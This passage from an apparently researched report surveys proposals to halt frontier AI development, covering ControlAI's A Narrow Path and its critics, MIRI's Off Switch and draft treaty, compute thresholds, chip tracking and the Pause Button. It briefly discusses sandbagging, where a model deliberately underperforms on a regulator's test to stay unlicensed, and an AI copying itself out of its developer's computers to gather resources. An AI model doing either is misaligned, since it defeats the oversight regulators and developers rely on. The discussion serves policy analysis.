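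### The red-teaming sprint and other criticism

In June 2025, Apart Research, which runs short research competitions, held a weekend sprint in which participants looked for weaknesses in the six policies of Phase 0. One entrant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, reviewed all six, and Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path* reproduces the summary. Giftson T found some definitions vague and the policies on AI capabilities technically unsound. Giftson T also found that the licensing system seemed unfair, that there was no planning for rare disasters, and that states had too little reason to sign.

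The entry is one participant's work, not a verdict of the sprint, but its reviewer agreed about the incentives and singled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Sandbagging is a serious problem for the remote-worker test because a model that could tell when a regulator was testing it might perform just below the workers and stay unlicensed. The proposal already puts the burden of proof on developers for breakout and unbounded AIs, which helps a little, but a model can fool developers in the same way.

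Giftson T wanted oversight to begin at chip manufacturing and proposed a moratorium on general-purpose AI until the tools for analyzing it are adequate. This would bring the plan much closer to a halt, but Giftson T did not think the changes would guarantee 20 years without superintelligence. ControlAI does not appear to have replied publicly.

The complaint about incentives is partly about timing, because countries are supposed to accept restrictions in Phase 0, while the shared laboratory and its benefits come in Phase 1. China is the hardest case. The threat of losing foreign chips gives it a good reason to comply while its AI companies depend on them, but that reason weakens as China learns to make its own.

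A Narrow Path also calls for national regulators to be independent of politics, which is unrealistic in a one-party state, and local officials may protect a company that brings their region money and prestige. During China's clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong underreported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. The nuclear industry is a more hopeful precedent, because IAEA inspectors work in China alongside national agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. A treaty could probably do without independent regulators if foreign inspectors could check the national regulators' work.

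Other readers objected to how Miotti and colleagues argue. One checked the introduction and judged that about half its claims had proper support. The footnote for the claim that AI could rival humans cited a 2023 magazine article about giving ChatGPT an IQ test. The reader thought the claim was probably true and the sourcing no worse than usual for advocacy.

### ControlAI's campaigns in 2025 and 2026

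ControlAI has since pressed for the parts of the plan that one country can adopt alone. In its 2025 submission, it proposed making the US AI Safety Institute an independent regulator, with commissioners from both parties and funding from the companies it oversees. In its country brief, it asks other governments to do the same with their own institutes. ControlAI still proposes the four bans, with a few additions. For instance, the rule against breakout now also covers access that a developer has authorized but the regulator considers unsafe.

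The international part changed more, at least for the American audience. ControlAI told the White House that a treaty on AI would be "the biggest deal in human history". Under it, other countries, including China, would accept American standards, impose equivalent rules on their companies and governments, and pay their share of the cost. This may have been a shrewd pitch to the Trump administration, but it is hard to imagine China signing such a treaty, and its terms do not fit well with a board on which several powers hold vetoes.

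By June 2026, Miotti was campaigning for a simpler plan, an international ban on superintelligence that would start with a ban in the United States. Member countries would prevent anyone from building it on their territory and respond to attempts elsewhere with export controls, sanctions and cooperation between intelligence services. Unlike Yudkowsky, he did not mention airstrikes. He also did not mention the 20-year period or any compute threshold. To show that monitoring is feasible, he pointed out that the Federation of American Scientists had used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large AI data center in the United Arab Emirates, though such images cannot show whether the data center is training a forbidden model.

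The support Miotti could point to was political. In the fall of 2025, leading AI scientists had called for a ban alongside public figures as politically distant as Susan Rice, a national security adviser to President Obama, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. More than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada had warned of the danger and asked for binding limits, though Miotti did not say how much of this ControlAI had brought about. The US government had set up voluntary reviews of new models before release and had used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models, which forced the company to disable both. Miotti thought these measures fell far short, and he saw little appetite in Washington for an international agreement.

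## Proposals to build the means to stop before stopping, 2025

Most of the plans from 2023 and 2024 would have had governments restrict AI first and improve the monitoring afterward. Miotti, for example, wanted a treaty and inspectors straight away, with better chips to follow. In 2025, several groups proposed that governments first build the ability to halt AI training, while training went on, and use it if they later decided they had to.

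MIRI moved in this direction in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, which answered the same White House request for comments as ControlAI did. MIRI recommended more government capacity, coordination with China and limits on the spread of dangerous AI, and presented these as flexible options that would be useful whatever one thinks of the risk of extinction.

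In May, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) made the full argument for building the means to halt frontier AI training before halting it. Barnett and Scher, who work on MIRI's Technical Governance Team, consider a worldwide halt the most credible way to avoid human extinction. But they saw too little political will for one, so they mainly asked that humanity "preserve the option to halt".

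### The Off Switch and its alternatives

Barnett and Scher call this option an Off Switch. It consists of the technology, laws and institutions needed to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Using it fully would bring about the Halt, their term for a moratorium on both developing and deploying frontier AI. The Off Switch could also be used in a more limited way, to impose a shorter halt or to stop only some kinds of AI work.

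Barnett and Scher compare this path with three others and rate how much of each major risk the four carry. In a US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI everywhere. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies make most decisions. MIRI's *Summary* of the paper still described the world this way in April 2026. Under Threat of Sabotage, the great powers keep AI weak by threatening to damage each other's projects.

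| Path | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or bad values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

In the first row, Barnett and Scher seem to assume that countries manage to cooperate, which may be the hardest part. They also assume that superintelligence would be hard to control. Someone who expects it to be easy would rate the National Project's risk of loss of control much lower. Barnett and Scher list both assumptions among the points on which readers may disagree.

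The Off Switch does no better than Light-Touch in the last column, presumably because an institution that can stop any AI project could abuse that power. Barnett and Scher think this danger is smaller if many countries build the system together, under the same rules, than if one country wins the race and imposes a halt on the rest. This is one reason they favor starting early.

They doubt that the sabotage path would be stable, because a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival states to monitor the project and interfere.

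### A short pause followed by a long moratorium

An emergency might trigger the Halt, for instance if an AI copied itself out of its developer's computers and began gathering resources. Governments would then have to deal with that AI first. They could also halt before anything went wrong. Barnett and Scher point out that a useful warning may never come.

The next step is a short pause of months to years, because the controls for a halt lasting decades will not be ready at the start. During the pause, governments would negotiate an agreement, decide exactly which activities to ban and set up the monitoring.

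If American companies were far enough ahead, the United States could pause alone at first. This sacrifice might lead other countries to take its concern more seriously. But a rival with as much computing power could catch up within months, as in Gan's model. Barnett and Scher accept that if the American lead is small, China would have to pause at the same time.

The long moratorium would depend on the controls built during the pause. It could last years, decades or centuries, so it would have to apply worldwide and survive changes of government. Barnett and Scher say it would need to be more durable than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left three years later. Some AI would remain legal, such as narrow systems for biology and medicine, and the list would grow as scientists learned more. Governments might also allow one closely guarded international project to continue,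 similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory.

Barnett and Scher offer little on interim controls. Their paper is a research agenda with about 400 questions, and many of the controls appear only as questions. For example, they ask how inspectors with little access to a large cluster could most simply confirm that it is not doing dangerous work, and suggest power monitoring and limits on the connections between chips as possible answers. They also ask whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow.

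Training could resume once humanity had "justified confidence" that it would not lead to catastrophe. Barnett and Scher expect reaching that confidence to take years or decades of research, and they say the field does not have even a theoretical plan for doing so. They do not say who would judge when the condition has been met.

### What a halt would require

Two months later, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, listed 35 measures that a halt might use. They rated 15 as highly ready, meaning that these face no technological obstacle. Another 12 need significant work, and eight have no working prototype. The table gives examples from each group.

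| Purpose | Ready | Needs significant work | No working prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating chips | Tracking shipments, inspecting data centers | Moving chips into a few registered sites | Secure location tracking built into chips |
| Controlling chip production | Spotting new factories, confirming that a factory has closed | Restricting equipment and materials | Checking that new chips contain the agreed controls |
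| Monitoring chip use | Compute thresholds, controls at the data center | Chips that can only run inference | Controls in chips or software, monitoring of home computers |
| Monitoring developers | Outside tests of models, espionage, whistleblowers | Auditors inside companies | AI auditors |
| Limiting the spread of AI | Restricting the open release of models | Protecting model weights and secret algorithms | Models that outsiders cannot retrain |
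| Restricting research | Tracking key researchers | Defining and banning dangerous research | None listed |

The ratings cover only technology. Satellites and electricity meters can confirm that a chip factory has closed, but Taiwan would first have to agree to close it. The high rating for "controls at the data center" also looks generous. The category includes switches that turn chips off, which are simple, but also methods of identifying a chip's work from outside measurements. In 2024, Scher himself had little confidence in using power meters to identify that work.

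Barnett and colleagues then matched the measures to five plans. All five need substantial control over AI chips, whether by tracking them, monitoring data centers or limiting production. Most also need tight security for finished models and limits on their open release, because governments cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. Most rely on some of the measures that are furthest from ready.

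In the Last-minute Wake-up, one of the two new plans, governments do nothing substantial until AI is very advanced and has already caused serious harm. They deal with the emergency, then impose strict worldwide limits on training and ban research into better algorithms. How disruptive these measures are depends on how good verification is by then.

Barnett and colleagues think that in an emergency it would be fairly easy to shut down an AI confined to data centers, but they are not sure anyone could stop one that had spread to personal computers. The ideas they list for further research include cutting off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics.

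The other new plan, a Chip Production Moratorium, would stop production of advanced AI chips. Barnett and colleagues expected the world's AI computing power to grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, so the chips needed for dangerous AI may not exist yet. Only a few dozen advanced factories make these chips, and rival countries could easily check whether production had stopped without knowing what any chip was doing. Barnett and colleagues think this alone might delay dangerous AI by decades.

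That seems optimistic unless research slows as well. If algorithms keep becoming three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years today's chips could do work that now takes a hundred times as many. Researchers need chips for their experiments, so a fixed supply might slow them, but Barnett and Scher had listed the size of that effect as an open question.

The other three plans were already public. *A Narrow Path* needs compute thresholds and a licensing system. *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, relies mainly on controls built into chips, the technology Barnett and colleagues rate lowest. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, is a version of the sabotage path. It depends on countries being able to observe and disrupt each other's projects, and on export controls and security to keep AI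 away from terrorists.

Barnett and colleagues describe their ratings as preliminary. They say a halt should be reversible "once safety is assured" but do not propose a test for safety.

The list also interested people who would not necessarily support a halt. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies a halt would affect most. In *Import AI 421*, he found it helpful to set out dispassionately what stopping would take. He wrote that society could not currently choose to stop the creation of superintelligence even if it wanted to, and he thought it should have that ability.

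### The Pause Button

In June 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues published a design for a Compute Pause Button, a system for stopping training runs above an agreed size. The group, which included Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, worked on it through a research program called AI Safety Camp.

The main trigger would be total training FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues give 10^25 FLOP as an example of a ceiling and 10^20 FLOP per second as an example of a limit on a cluster's capacity, but do not commit to either. The two numbers fit together poorly, because a cluster at the capacity limit, about 100,000 H100s, could reach the ceiling in three days.

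They considered using tests of dangerous capabilities as the trigger, but such tests cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. They would instead use broad tests of ability to update the ceiling. If a new model matched the best earlier one with less computing, an expert panel could lower the ceiling. That would help with later models, but regulators would learn about the improvement only after someone had trained the more efficient model.

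The system has three layers. The technical layer consists of controls that limit what the chips can do, and Al Ramiah and colleagues collected estimates of how long each would take to develop.

| Control | How it works | Development time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | A chip stops after a set number of FLOP until it gets a new license | Within a year | Tampering and forged licenses |
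| Fixed sets | Slow connections keep chips in small groups | Under a year | Distributed training |
| Model locking | Chips encrypt a finished model, which then needs a key to run elsewhere | One to five years | The developer can still misuse the model itself |
| Tamper-proof FLOP caps | A sealed processor beside the chip counts FLOP and enforces a limit | Several years | Splitting a run into smaller ones |

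Licensing would give the authority the most direct way to halt the chips. If it refused to renew the licenses, the chips would stop when their allowance ran out, even without an internet connection. With today's chips, the control would run in firmware, which a well-funded government could probably alter.

Spread over 100,000 H100s, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes only 10^20 per chip, or about three days of work. An allowance small enough to prevent the run would also stop a chip after three days of answering customers' questions. The authority would have to renew licenses constantly and find another way to learn which chips were training. The sealed processors, which are years away, could solve this by attaching a receipt to each intermediate result, so that an inspector could add up the FLOP that went into a particular model.

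Fixed sets, which limit the connection speed between groups of chips so that they can't be combined for large training runs, are becoming less useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind work that cut the connection speed needed for distributed training by a factor of about a hundred.

The second layer would make chips traceable. Factories would report what they produce, a registry would record every change of ownership, and cloud companies would check the identities of large customers, as banks do. The third layer is legal. Governments would license exports and set production quotas, much as the US Drug Enforcement Administration limits how much of a controlled drug manufacturers may make each year.

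For each control, governments would write the rules, build enforcement into the sale and use of chips, and then audit the results. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this to a tax system, with its tax code, payroll withholding and audits. They suggest that the registry and the customer checks could begin voluntarily, before any treaty. But they do not expect voluntary rules to be enough, because a company or country could gain too much by breaking them. Firmware licensing would come before the sealed processors.

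They set no date for finishing the system and cite a forecast that leading companies could cross dangerous thresholds as early as 2027 or 2028. Several years of research starting in 2025 might end too late. They point to Operation Warp Speed, the American program for COVID-19 vaccines, as a precedent for moving faster. It cut a process of five to ten years to less than one, partly by having companies start manufacturing before regulators approved the vaccines.

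PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* has a shorter list of recommendations for governments: designing the licensing firmware, forcing chip designers to adopt it, creating a body to issue the licenses, finding out who has AI chips now, and investing in tamper-proof hardware. PauseAI also notes that part of the means to stop already exists. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips, and these machines can be switched off remotely. Switching them off could stop new production but would not affect chips already in use.

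Al Ramiah and colleagues do not explain how a government should enforce a pause if it needs one before the system is finished. They also do not set conditions for resuming. They call the pause temporary and would have the licensing authority decide on renewals according to the current level of risk, but they do not define an acceptable level.

### Whether building should come first

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should start building institutions now and spend almost without limit on them. Recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers takes years, they argue, and governments that wait for clear evidence of danger may not have enough time. They hold this view even though they think a treaty banning frontier AI would be bad policy. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, likewise recommended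 in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

Building the means to halt training before halting it attracts people who would oppose a halt, but they may never agree to use what they have built. Winter and Bullock would regulate only if an intolerable risk became clear. Barnett and Scher warn that using the Off Switch too late would be fatal. They also leave open who should control the switch and how many false alarms would be acceptable.

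The economic case for testing the equipment before a halt is that companies can keep serving customers during the tests, and a fault in the licensing firmware does far less damage in a trial than when every data center depends on it.

But the task grows while the means to stop are being built. If computing power grows tenfold and algorithms become nine times as efficient during a two-year build, the world's capacity to train AI rises about ninetyfold. Many of the new chips will lack the necessary controls, as Shavit warned in 2023. MIRI adds that controlling chips will be much less promising if the supply chain expands first.

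Delay can also change what the system has to do. If developers train a dangerous model in the meantime, a limit on training would no longer be enough, and governments would have to monitor inference and the further training of existing models, which can use far less computing power and happen in many more places than training a new model. If the model's weights leak, there may be no way to switch it off.

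*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes getting rid of advanced AI computing power and rejects the idea of building a system to monitor AI chips. Its aim is that people do not have to choose between government surveillance and terrorists with AI-designed weapons. Inspectors would have much less to watch, but the world would lose most of the AI services it already uses.

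Neither MIRI nor PauseAI preferred to wait. MIRI calls a global halt the only sufficient response and recommends starting with the Off Switch if a halt is not yet politically possible. PauseAI does not think it is too early to halt. The readiness ratings partly support them, because governments that agreed to halt could already inspect known data centers, switch off their chips and watch the factories. Without better tools, an early halt would be expensive and might miss hidden chips, but it would not require a new invention.

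## MIRI's draft agreement, November 2025: what stops and how chips are found

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the case for an early halt to a mass audience in September 2025 with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wanted governments to gather the world's AI chips into sites that inspectors could watch. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, they wanted an international authority to monitor every cluster larger than eight of the best GPUs of 2024. The threat of bombing data centers would back up the rules, as in Yudkowsky's 2023 article.

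Two months later, four members of MIRI's Technical Governance Team turned this demand into a draft treaty of fifteen articles, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that stops general AI from advancing, while people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues did not expect governments to sign it soon. They offered it as a goal to work toward and described most of its numbers as best guesses.

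### What training would stop

The draft sets three limits on training, all of them in FLOP.

| Kind of training | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training, including any further training of an older model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Any other training | Above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Any training | Below 10^22 FLOP | Free |

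Post-training is training done after a model's main run, for example to make it better at writing code. The draft also counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training. Scher and colleagues gave post-training a separate, lower limit because many strong models are already public. By their count, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and people had downloaded many of them. Governments cannot stop people from using a downloaded model, but they may be able to stop anyone from improving it much.

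A developer who wants to train in the monitored range would first give its code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP the run would use to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's inspectorate. American and Chinese inspectors at the data center would then both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and the inspectorate could pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. The inspectorate could also make exceptions to the limits for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

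Developers can't get around the limits by using less precise arithmetic. Chips perform more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit numbers, but the draft counts each operation in full.

### How the limits compare with today's models

The limit for new models is very low by the standards of 2026. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested the same limit in 2023 for everyone outside their consortium, and GPT-4 exceeded it more than tenfold.

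| Model | Training FLOP | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 0.3 times |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3 × 10^24 | 3 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 4 × 10^24 | 4 times |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | 5 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 500 times |

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run for which Epoch AI gives a compute figure. Many developers do not publish the numbers needed to calculate one, so larger runs may have taken place since. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued after Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, or 5,000 times the limit. Epoch AI separately projected that around 30 notable models would have passed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027.

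The ban would stop every frontier developer. It would also stop many companies and universities well behind the frontier, because a training run of 10^24 FLOP costs only around a million dollars.

In *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, MIRI says it set the limit so low mainly because nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a superintelligence. Developers use formulas called scaling laws to predict, from small experiments, how accurately a larger model will guess the next piece of text. But these formulas don't predict what the model will be able to do with that accuracy, and they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. The world would miss out on some useful AI if the limit were too low, but MIRI thinks everyone could die if it were too high. It compares the choice to braking in fog with a cliff somewhere ahead.

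MIRI also left room for better algorithms during the one or two years it expected to pass before the agreement took effect.

MIRI describes the compute limits as a gamble. The agreement would rely on 10^24 FLOP being too little to train a superintelligence with the methods known when it takes effect. It would also rely on secret research not making 10^22 FLOP enough, because nobody would monitor smaller runs. If efficiency triples each year, the rate MIRI cites, a run of 10^24 FLOP could match Grok 4 in less than six years, and MIRI says newer data points to a faster trend. The limits can last for decades only if the draft's restrictions on research also work.

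The post-training limit seems the least certain of the three. MIRI acknowledges that researchers know much less about how post-training affects a model's abilities than about the effects of the main training run. A developer who starts from a model like Grok 4 already benefits from 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training, and 10^23 more might improve the model's abilities a little or a lot.

### The 16-chip limit

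The draft requires monitoring only for covered chip clusters, which are sets of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would be a covered cluster if they were in the same building, but two would not. Because the draft measures capacity, an unmonitored cluster could have at most eight chips if each were twice as fast as an H100.

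Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit the limits on training. They assume 8-bit arithmetic, at which an H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and 50% utilization. They call this realistic but optimistic. It makes each chip about two and a half times as fast as in the tables earlier in this report. Sixteen chips then perform about 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP per second, and the training formula gives:

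Time to 10^22 FLOP = 10^22 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

Time to 10^24 FLOP = 10^24 ÷ (1.58 × 10^16) = 63 million seconds, or two years

Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could thus pass the threshold for needing approval after a week of training. Training a forbidden new model would take them two years. MIRI notes that no known training run has lasted nearly that long, and thinks someone might notice. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could do the same amount of training in 2.8 hours.

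A small cluster could more easily break the limit on post-training, which is 10^23 FLOP. Sixteen chips would reach it in 73 days, so the owner of a small, legal cluster could illegally improve a downloaded model within three months. Inspectors would have no routine way to detect this.

The limit looks strict compared with frontier training, since 16 H100s would need a thousand years to match the computing used for Grok 4. An agreement meant only to prevent runs of that size could leave much larger clusters unregulated. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because they do not know where the danger starts and because algorithms may improve despite the ban. They say the limit might have to drop to eight H100s, the number in the book.

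A lower limit is harder to enforce, though. Scher and colleagues think it is easy to find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably fairly easy to find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding one to be quite difficult below 100. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". The rule for the smallest clusters would therefore depend largely on owners obeying the law.

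### Finding the chips, from day 1 to year 2

Article V would have each country find its covered clusters, register them and bring them into declared facilities open to inspection. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a possible search that starts with the largest clusters, which could break the training limits fastest.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by | Most useful ways to find it |
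|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellites, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Payments to owners, sting operations, watching the black market |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Payments to owners, sting operations, watching the black market |
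| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Owners of covered clusters of every size would also have to report them. The other methods are there to catch those who don't.

On the first day, officials and foreign inspectors would go to every data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly to stop anyone from taking chips away. Aircraft and satellites would watch for suspicious movements. Most of these data centers could keep serving customers once the inspectors had installed their equipment. Chipmakers would also start adding location tracking to their chips' security updates. Owners could avoid the tracking by refusing the updates, so Scher and colleagues expect tracking to help more with private owners than with governments.

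Over the next nine days, the search would move to clusters of more than 1,000 chips. Satellites are less useful for finding clusters this small, so investigators would go through the records of chipmakers and server companies and interview people who build and maintain data centers. Inspectors would visit any site that used an unusual amount of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminum smelter, in case somebody has turned one into a data center.

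By day 100, the search should have covered every cluster of more than 100 chips. Sales records are less reliable for clusters near this size, since the chips may have been resold several times. Police could pose as buyers or sellers of chips, and governments could pay owners to come forward. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would generally have to move to a larger facility, and foreign inspectors would accompany the major transfers. The rest of the two years would be spent on clusters of between 16 and 100 chips.

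This schedule is fast, and the first deadlines depend on work done before the agreement starts. Scher and colleagues assume that governments would already be tracking clusters of more than 1,000 within their borders, and would already have trained inspectors and prepared buildings for the chips that have to move. Without that preparation, the day 10 deadline looks unrealistic, especially since Scher and colleagues are unsure how easily a cluster of 1,000 can be found.

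Although the whole search takes two years, Scher and colleagues expect it to bring most AI chips under monitoring within days, because a small number of huge clusters hold most of them. Colossus 2 alone has as much capacity as about 92,000 clusters of 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues estimated the search's speed by fitting a Pareto distribution to a public dataset of AI supercomputers. This curve is often used for things like wealth, where a few people hold most of the total. The estimate is plausible for commercial data centers but is of little use for clusters that somebody has deliberately hidden.

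The deadlines are also close to the time a cluster of each size needs for a banned run. A cluster of 1,000, for example, needs 12 days and should be on the register by day 10. But a cluster just below 10,000 would also have until day 10, when it could have performed about 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly twice what DeepSeek-R1 took. A cluster just below 1,000 could do the same by day 100, and one just below 100 could perform about 6 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of the second year.

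So a hidden cluster of fewer than 10,000 chips could break the ban before its deadline, but its owner would end up with less than 2% of the computing used to train Grok 4. This is a strength of the timetable, but only if the authorities meet the deadlines and nobody links several hidden clusters together.

### Two deadlines for the smallest clusters

Article V gives each country 120 days from the start of the agreement to find all its covered clusters, list them and consolidate them in declared facilities, but the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

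The dates may have different purposes. In the appendix, all covered clusters should have been reported by day 100, so the remaining time could be for catching owners who didn't report. But the same appendix gives year 2 as the date for registering clusters of 16, and Article V requires governments to find the clusters, not just collect reports. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues mention a staged search as an alternative to a single deadline, and in the appendix they make it the plan.

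A country that followed the appendix exactly would be in breach of Article V on day 121. Under the draft's dispute procedure, other members could demand an explanation within five days, and a confirmed violation could lead to sanctions. The United States and China might spend the first months of the halt arguing about university clusters. They might instead quietly agree to ignore the deadline, but then a government caught with 5,000 undeclared chips on day 150 could say that its search was running late like everyone else's.

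The 120 days may be too short to move even the clusters that everyone knows about. Scher and colleagues point out that the declared facilities may need to expand before they have room for all the chips, so a country could find its clusters on time and still miss the deadline.

The ban on training applies from the first day, but because of this gap, governments could take up to two years to learn whether the operators of the smallest clusters are obeying it. One such cluster poses little threat, but a hundred, each with just under 100 chips, would have nearly 10,000 chips in total. If a secret project could link them over the internet with a 30% computing penalty, the figure Scher and Thiergart used in their example of distributed training, then within the two years it could perform almost as many operations as Grok 4's training took. The true penalty for such small clusters might be much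 higher, and the project would have to keep a hundred sites secret.

A slow search also gives owners a reason to split up large clusters. If a company divided 9,000 chips among 100 buildings, its deadline would move from day 10 to year 2. Article V forbids this, and inspectors would be at the largest data centers from the first day. But the rule would not apply during negotiations, when everyone would already know that the limits were coming.

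Governments could remove the conflict by writing the stages into Article V. The notes give the example of ten days for clusters of more than 100,000 chips and another 30 days for those of more than 10,000. Scher and colleagues worry that stages give states more opportunity to hide chips. That is true, but the appendix already allows the delay. With separate legal deadlines, members could at least treat a missing cluster of 5,000 chips as a serious violation without having to treat a missing cluster of 20 the same way.

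### Secret government projects

A government might find all the chips its companies own and still keep a secret data center for itself. Scher and colleagues regard this as one of the main challenges, because a country that wants to cheat can undermine its own search.

Their first answer is that a large data center needs a lot of power. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the example of a data center inside a mountain. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a military bunker in Colorado, has diesel generators that could probably run about 10,000 of the most advanced AI chips. Those chips would use about one tank truck of diesel a day, and 200,000 chips would use 20 truckloads. Power lines would be easier for satellites to see than trucks, and burying them would take time and leave other traces.

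Watching for fuel deliveries works well against a training run on the scale of Grok 4, which would take 10,000 chips more than a year and a half and require a truckload of fuel every day. It works poorly at the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, which the same chips would reach in 28 hours on one or two truckloads. A bunker that already had its chips could break the ban before anyone noticed the deliveries, although the resulting model would still be far behind the frontier.

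Power use is one of several clues to a secret project. Even a carefully divided project employs many people, and the draft provides asylum for them and their families if they come forward. Governments would promise not to hide anything from each other's satellites. The United States and China would each run their own investigations, with access to everything the inspectorate learned.

If evidence pointed to a particular site, members could ask for a challenge inspection, and the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could search anyone leaving the site. Each country would receive at most 20 such inspections a year.

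But a challenge inspection needs the consent of the whole Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection of its own territory. The draft takes the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. The veto would probably make the draft easier to sign. But if one of the two countries ran a secret project, which is the case that matters most, the veto would force the other to rely on its spies and treat a refusal as a sign of guilt.

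Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government data centers probably did not exist yet, and gave this as a reason to act soon. Koopmanschap and Barten's later analysis does not rule out such data centers.

Yudkowsky and Soares's answer concerns motives more than detection. The book's website argues that a government would be much less likely to cheat if its leaders understood that superintelligence would kill them and their families too. If both governments believed this, they would need less verification. A leader who signed mainly to slow down a rival would not have this reason to comply, so inspectors would have to plan for that case.

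### Smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers bring them in for profit. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s. These chips are missing from the sales records that investigators would use to find clusters of up to a few thousand chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the world had between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. The smuggled chips would thus be between less than 1% and about 8% of the total. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Under their assumptions, 100,000 H100s in one place could match Grok 4's training in about two months, and a million could do it in six days.

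Scher and colleagues would have investigators watch repair shops, resellers and smuggling networks, which they rate as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of up to 10,000 chips. Police in each country could run sting operations, and governments could offer to buy the chips or pay for their storage. Whistleblowers might also come forward. Scher and colleagues reason that if countries had signed the agreement, many people would be worried about AI and willing to report hidden chips.

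The Chinese government may be able to locate many of these chips easily. A company that bought smuggled H100s broke American rules and may well be running them in an ordinary data center that local officials know about. If China wanted the agreement to work, it could probably find a large share of them quickly, and payments would give owners a reason to cooperate. But smuggled chips would also be the obvious ones to hold back if China wanted to keep a reserve, because American investigators would have no record of who bought them.

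The estimate is so wide that if China declared 300,000 smuggled H100s, American inspectors could not tell whether that was all of them or less than a third. Under the draft, inspectors would track new chips from the factory, which would make them easier to account for, but this would not cover chips already sold.

### The cost to owners

Scher and colleagues argue that chips can be gathered into monitored sites without being confiscated. Companies would still own their chips and could use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Large data centers would stay where they are. The owner of a small cluster might have to send it to a larger facility and use it over the internet. Scher and colleagues do not consider this very burdensome, because customers of cloud companies already work this way.

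Governments could also buy chips or offer cheap electricity to owners who moved them. Scher and colleagues suggest that a legal basis in the United States could be the government's constitutional power to take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation.

The rule would affect hardly any private individuals, because sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, far more than a gaming computer or a hobbyist's server. MIRI compares a cluster of this size to the one at a well-funded university lab, so academic researchers would be among the smallest owners affected. Remote access would suit many of them, but it would work less well for a hospital that has to keep patient records on its own premises, or for a lab whose chips control equipment in the same room. Later chips will offer the same capacity for less money, which would bring more owners under the rule unless the inspectorate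 raised the limit.

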